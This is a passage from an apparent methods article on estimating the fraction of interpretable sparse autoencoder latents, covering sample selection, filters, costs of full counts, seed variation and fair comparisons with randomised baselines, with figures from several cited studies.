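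The sample contained 50 latents from each of three equal parts of the band between the 20th and 60th frequency percentiles. Screening removed latents that were active almost everywhere or fired in fewer than ten proteins, leaving 141 of the 150. For each remaining latent, a language model took the odd-one-out test described earlier.

| Criterion | Latents that pass | Share of 141 | Wilson 95% interval |
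|---|---|---|---|
| right in at least half of the trials | 17 | 12% | 8% to 18% |
| significantly better than guessing (p < 0.05) | 61 | 43% | 35% to 52% |

The paper uses the stricter criterion for all its results. The two intervals are far apart, so the choice of criterion matters much more here than sampling variation.

"Low frequency" in this study is relative. With 256 latents active on each residue, the average latent has a positive activation on 12.5% of residues, which would make it dense by the usual standard for language models. The study counts a latent as firing only when it reaches 60% of its maximum, which lowers the frequencies. Percentiles also depend on which latents are ranked. In another of the paper's analyses, which used a different rule for which latents are alive, the same panel spanned the 0th to 52nd percentiles. "The 20th to 60th percentiles" is therefore hard to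 apply to another dictionary unless the paper states which latents it ranked and how it measured their frequency.

The researchers say they chose this band after finding almost no crisply interpretable latents at high frequencies, so the 12% is a poor estimate for the whole dictionary. The band covers 40% of the ranked latents, so the general bounds put the interpretable fraction of the whole dictionary between about 5% and 65%. If the most frequent 40% contain almost no interpretable latents, as the earlier result suggests for at least some of them, the upper bound falls to about 25%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the rarest fifth, which the panel did not sample.

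The study's main question was whether researchers can save money by sending only promising latents to the judge. One sign of promise was stability, meaning that SAEs trained from other random seeds contain a similar latent. Another was firing mostly on a single amino acid.

| Latents sent to the judge | Number | Right in at least half of the trials | Share | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
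| whole panel | 141 | 17 | 12% | 8% to 18% |
| stable across seeds | 17 | 9 | 53% | 31% to 74% |
| mostly one amino acid | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

Both filters work well for finding interpretable latents with little effort. But rating only the stable latents, and reporting the result without the selection rule, would have given readers a figure of 53% instead of 12%. The stability filter also removed some of the most interesting latents. Five of the 17 latents that passed respond to functional sites in proteins, such as zinc-binding sites, and only one of these five was stable.

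Whether a latent passes the second filter depends partly on what the judge looks for. The judge was told to start from the identity of the amino acids, and a simple rule that compares only the amino acids was right in 36% of all trials, compared with 34% for the judge. Of the 17 latents that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with this rule. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, the judge did no better than guessing. So the 12% consists mostly of latents whose examples share an amino acid. A latent that responds to the shape of the surrounding protein could be meaningful and still fail.

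### Rating every latent

An author can avoid sampling by scoring every latent in the dictionary. The Boltz-1 researchers paid about $29 to judge 141 latents and estimate that all 2,048 would cost roughly $420. At the same price per latent, the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost almost $7 million. A random sample of 1,000 would cost about $200 and estimate the fraction to within a few percentage points, so a full count is rarely worth the expense if only the percentage is needed. A full count is useful for finding particular latents or studying small groups, such as the dense ones, since a sample of 1,000 might include only a handful of them.

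In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose generated explanations for all latents of two SAEs with 32,768 latents each. They scored each explanation by detection, using 100 text sequences on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the latents scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8, so 75% would count as interpretable with a cut-off of 0.62 and 25% with a cut-off of 0.8.

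It is unclear whether this count was complete, because some latents may not have had 100 active sequences. Paulo and Belrose do not say whether they dropped such latents, scored them as zero or tested them on fewer sequences. They counted firings over 10 million tokens. If they took the test sequences from the same text, a latent would need to fire on at least one token in 100,000. They report that only a few latents fire rarely, so the count probably left out few latents in these SAEs. In a wider dictionary, the same requirement could remove a large share of the latents, and "all latents" would then mean only those with enough examples.

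Even a complete count applies only to the SAE that was rated. When two SAEs differed only in their random seed, only 42% of the latents in each had a close match in the other. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no match in any of the other eight. For a much wider SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The fraction of interpretable latents may still be similar from seed to seed, since two SAEs can be equally interpretable with different latents, but a list of the interpretable latents from one seed would not apply to another. Latents that recurred in more of the SAEs also had higher scores on average, so counting only those that recur would raise the percentage, as it did for Boltz-1.

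### Using the same rule on both sides of a comparison

Many studies compare an interpretability score with a baseline, such as the score for a language model with random weights. If the author selects latents differently for the two scores, part of the difference between them comes from the selection. In the example dictionary of 100,000 latents, raising the frequency floor tenfold added ten points to the reported fraction. An author who applied the lower floor to the baseline and the higher one to the trained model would find a ten-point advantage for the trained model even if the two dictionaries were identical.

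Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used fuzzing to score 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. In many settings, the scores for trained and randomised models were similar. Scores were much lower for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so fuzzing can detect a complete lack of structure.

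In the randomised models, latents tended to fire on one token or a few, and this did not change from early to late layers. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An author who removed single-token latents from the trained models before comparing the two would have to remove them from the randomised models too. That could leave far fewer latents to compare, and the size of the loss would be worth reporting.

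Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison with the SAE itself. In one baseline, they initialized the latents' decoder directions at random and let training move them only slightly. In both the ordinary SAE and the baseline, they excluded latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million, then drew 200 from the remainder. The ordinary SAE had an average accuracy of 0.90 and the baseline 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract). They report that the cutoff removed at most about 1% of latents from the ordinary SAE and from two stricter baselines, so it can hardly have affected the comparisons between them.

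They also looked closely at the best-scoring of the 200 latents and found clear concepts even in the baselines, such as words for future events and deadlines. This shows that a largely random SAE can contain such latents, but estimating how common they are requires the full sample. In the baseline where the weights that decide when a latent fires stayed random, about 30% of the 200 latents scored above 0.7, with a confidence interval of 24% to 37%.

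The same rule can produce very different counted sets. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-7B's main activation vector. In the last layer they list, between 29% and 34% of latents were alive in the Gated SAEs, but only 1% to 3% were alive in the ordinary ones, which were 50% wider. A random draw from an ordinary SAE would almost always return a dead latent, so a rater can only compare the live ones.

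If 60% of live latents were interpretable in both the Gated SAEs and the ordinary ones, a comparison of live latents would show no difference. As a share of the whole dictionary, interpretable latents would make up 17% to 20% in the Gated SAEs and 1% to 2% in the ordinary ones. A Gated SAE would have more than 22,000 interpretable latents and an ordinary one fewer than 4,000.
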